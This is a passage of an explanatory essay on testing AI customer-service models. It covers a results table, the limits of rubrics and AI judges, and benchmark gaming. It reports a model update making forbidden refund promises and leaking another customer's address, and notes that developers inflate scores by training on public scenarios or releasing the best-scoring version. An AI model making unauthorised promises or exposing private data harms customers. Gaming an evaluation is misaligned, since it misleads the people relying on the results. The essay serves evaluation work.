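| Blames customers for lost parcels | 10 of 400 | 13 of 400 | No clear difference |
| Reveals another customer's address | 0 of 400 | 1 of 400 | Investigate |

The tester was right that B promises too many refunds, but the rate was 7%, not 30%. If upset customers send 200 emails a month, the update would make about 14 forbidden promises instead of 4. The result for lost parcels doesn't show that the models are equally good, since the update could still be worse by about three percentage points. The leaked address is a single case, but nobody would have found it without first suspecting it.

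No published study seems to have tested a complete protocol like this one. Each step addresses a known error, but AuditBench found that reasonable additions to ordinary chat don't always help. A company could test the protocol by planting a few known faults in a model and checking how many the testers find and confirm.

### What structure costs

A rubric narrows what a scorer looks for. Someone who has to check for forbidden refunds has little reason to report that the reply was also rude. Adding more questions only partly solves this, because a long rubric can make each score less accurate. When Opus 5 scored about forty behaviours at once, its ratings of test awareness were on average a point below the human rater's, and most of that gap disappeared when it scored test awareness separately. It may be better to keep the rubric short and give scorers a space to note anything else that seems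 odd. These comments shouldn't change the current result, but the company can treat them as new suspicions to test in the next round.

AI judges may share blind spots with the models they judge, as VibeCheck's failure to detect made-up facts suggests. If a model and its judge have both learned that a product's one-year guarantee lasts two years, the judge will accept the mistake. A second judge trained on similar data may well accept it too, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Using judges from different AI companies should reduce this problem, but some answers need checking against the seller's own records.

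Developers can also train a model to do well on a published protocol. Petri's scenarios are public, and Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A developer that never trains on the scenarios can still inflate its results by releasing whichever version of a model scores best, as some companies did on Arena's leaderboard.

The company in the example can publish its method but keep its emails private and choose new ones each time. Outsiders then can't check whether the emails were a fair sample, unless an independent evaluator has access to them. New emails also make it harder to compare this year's model with last year's, because the company would have to run the old model on them too.
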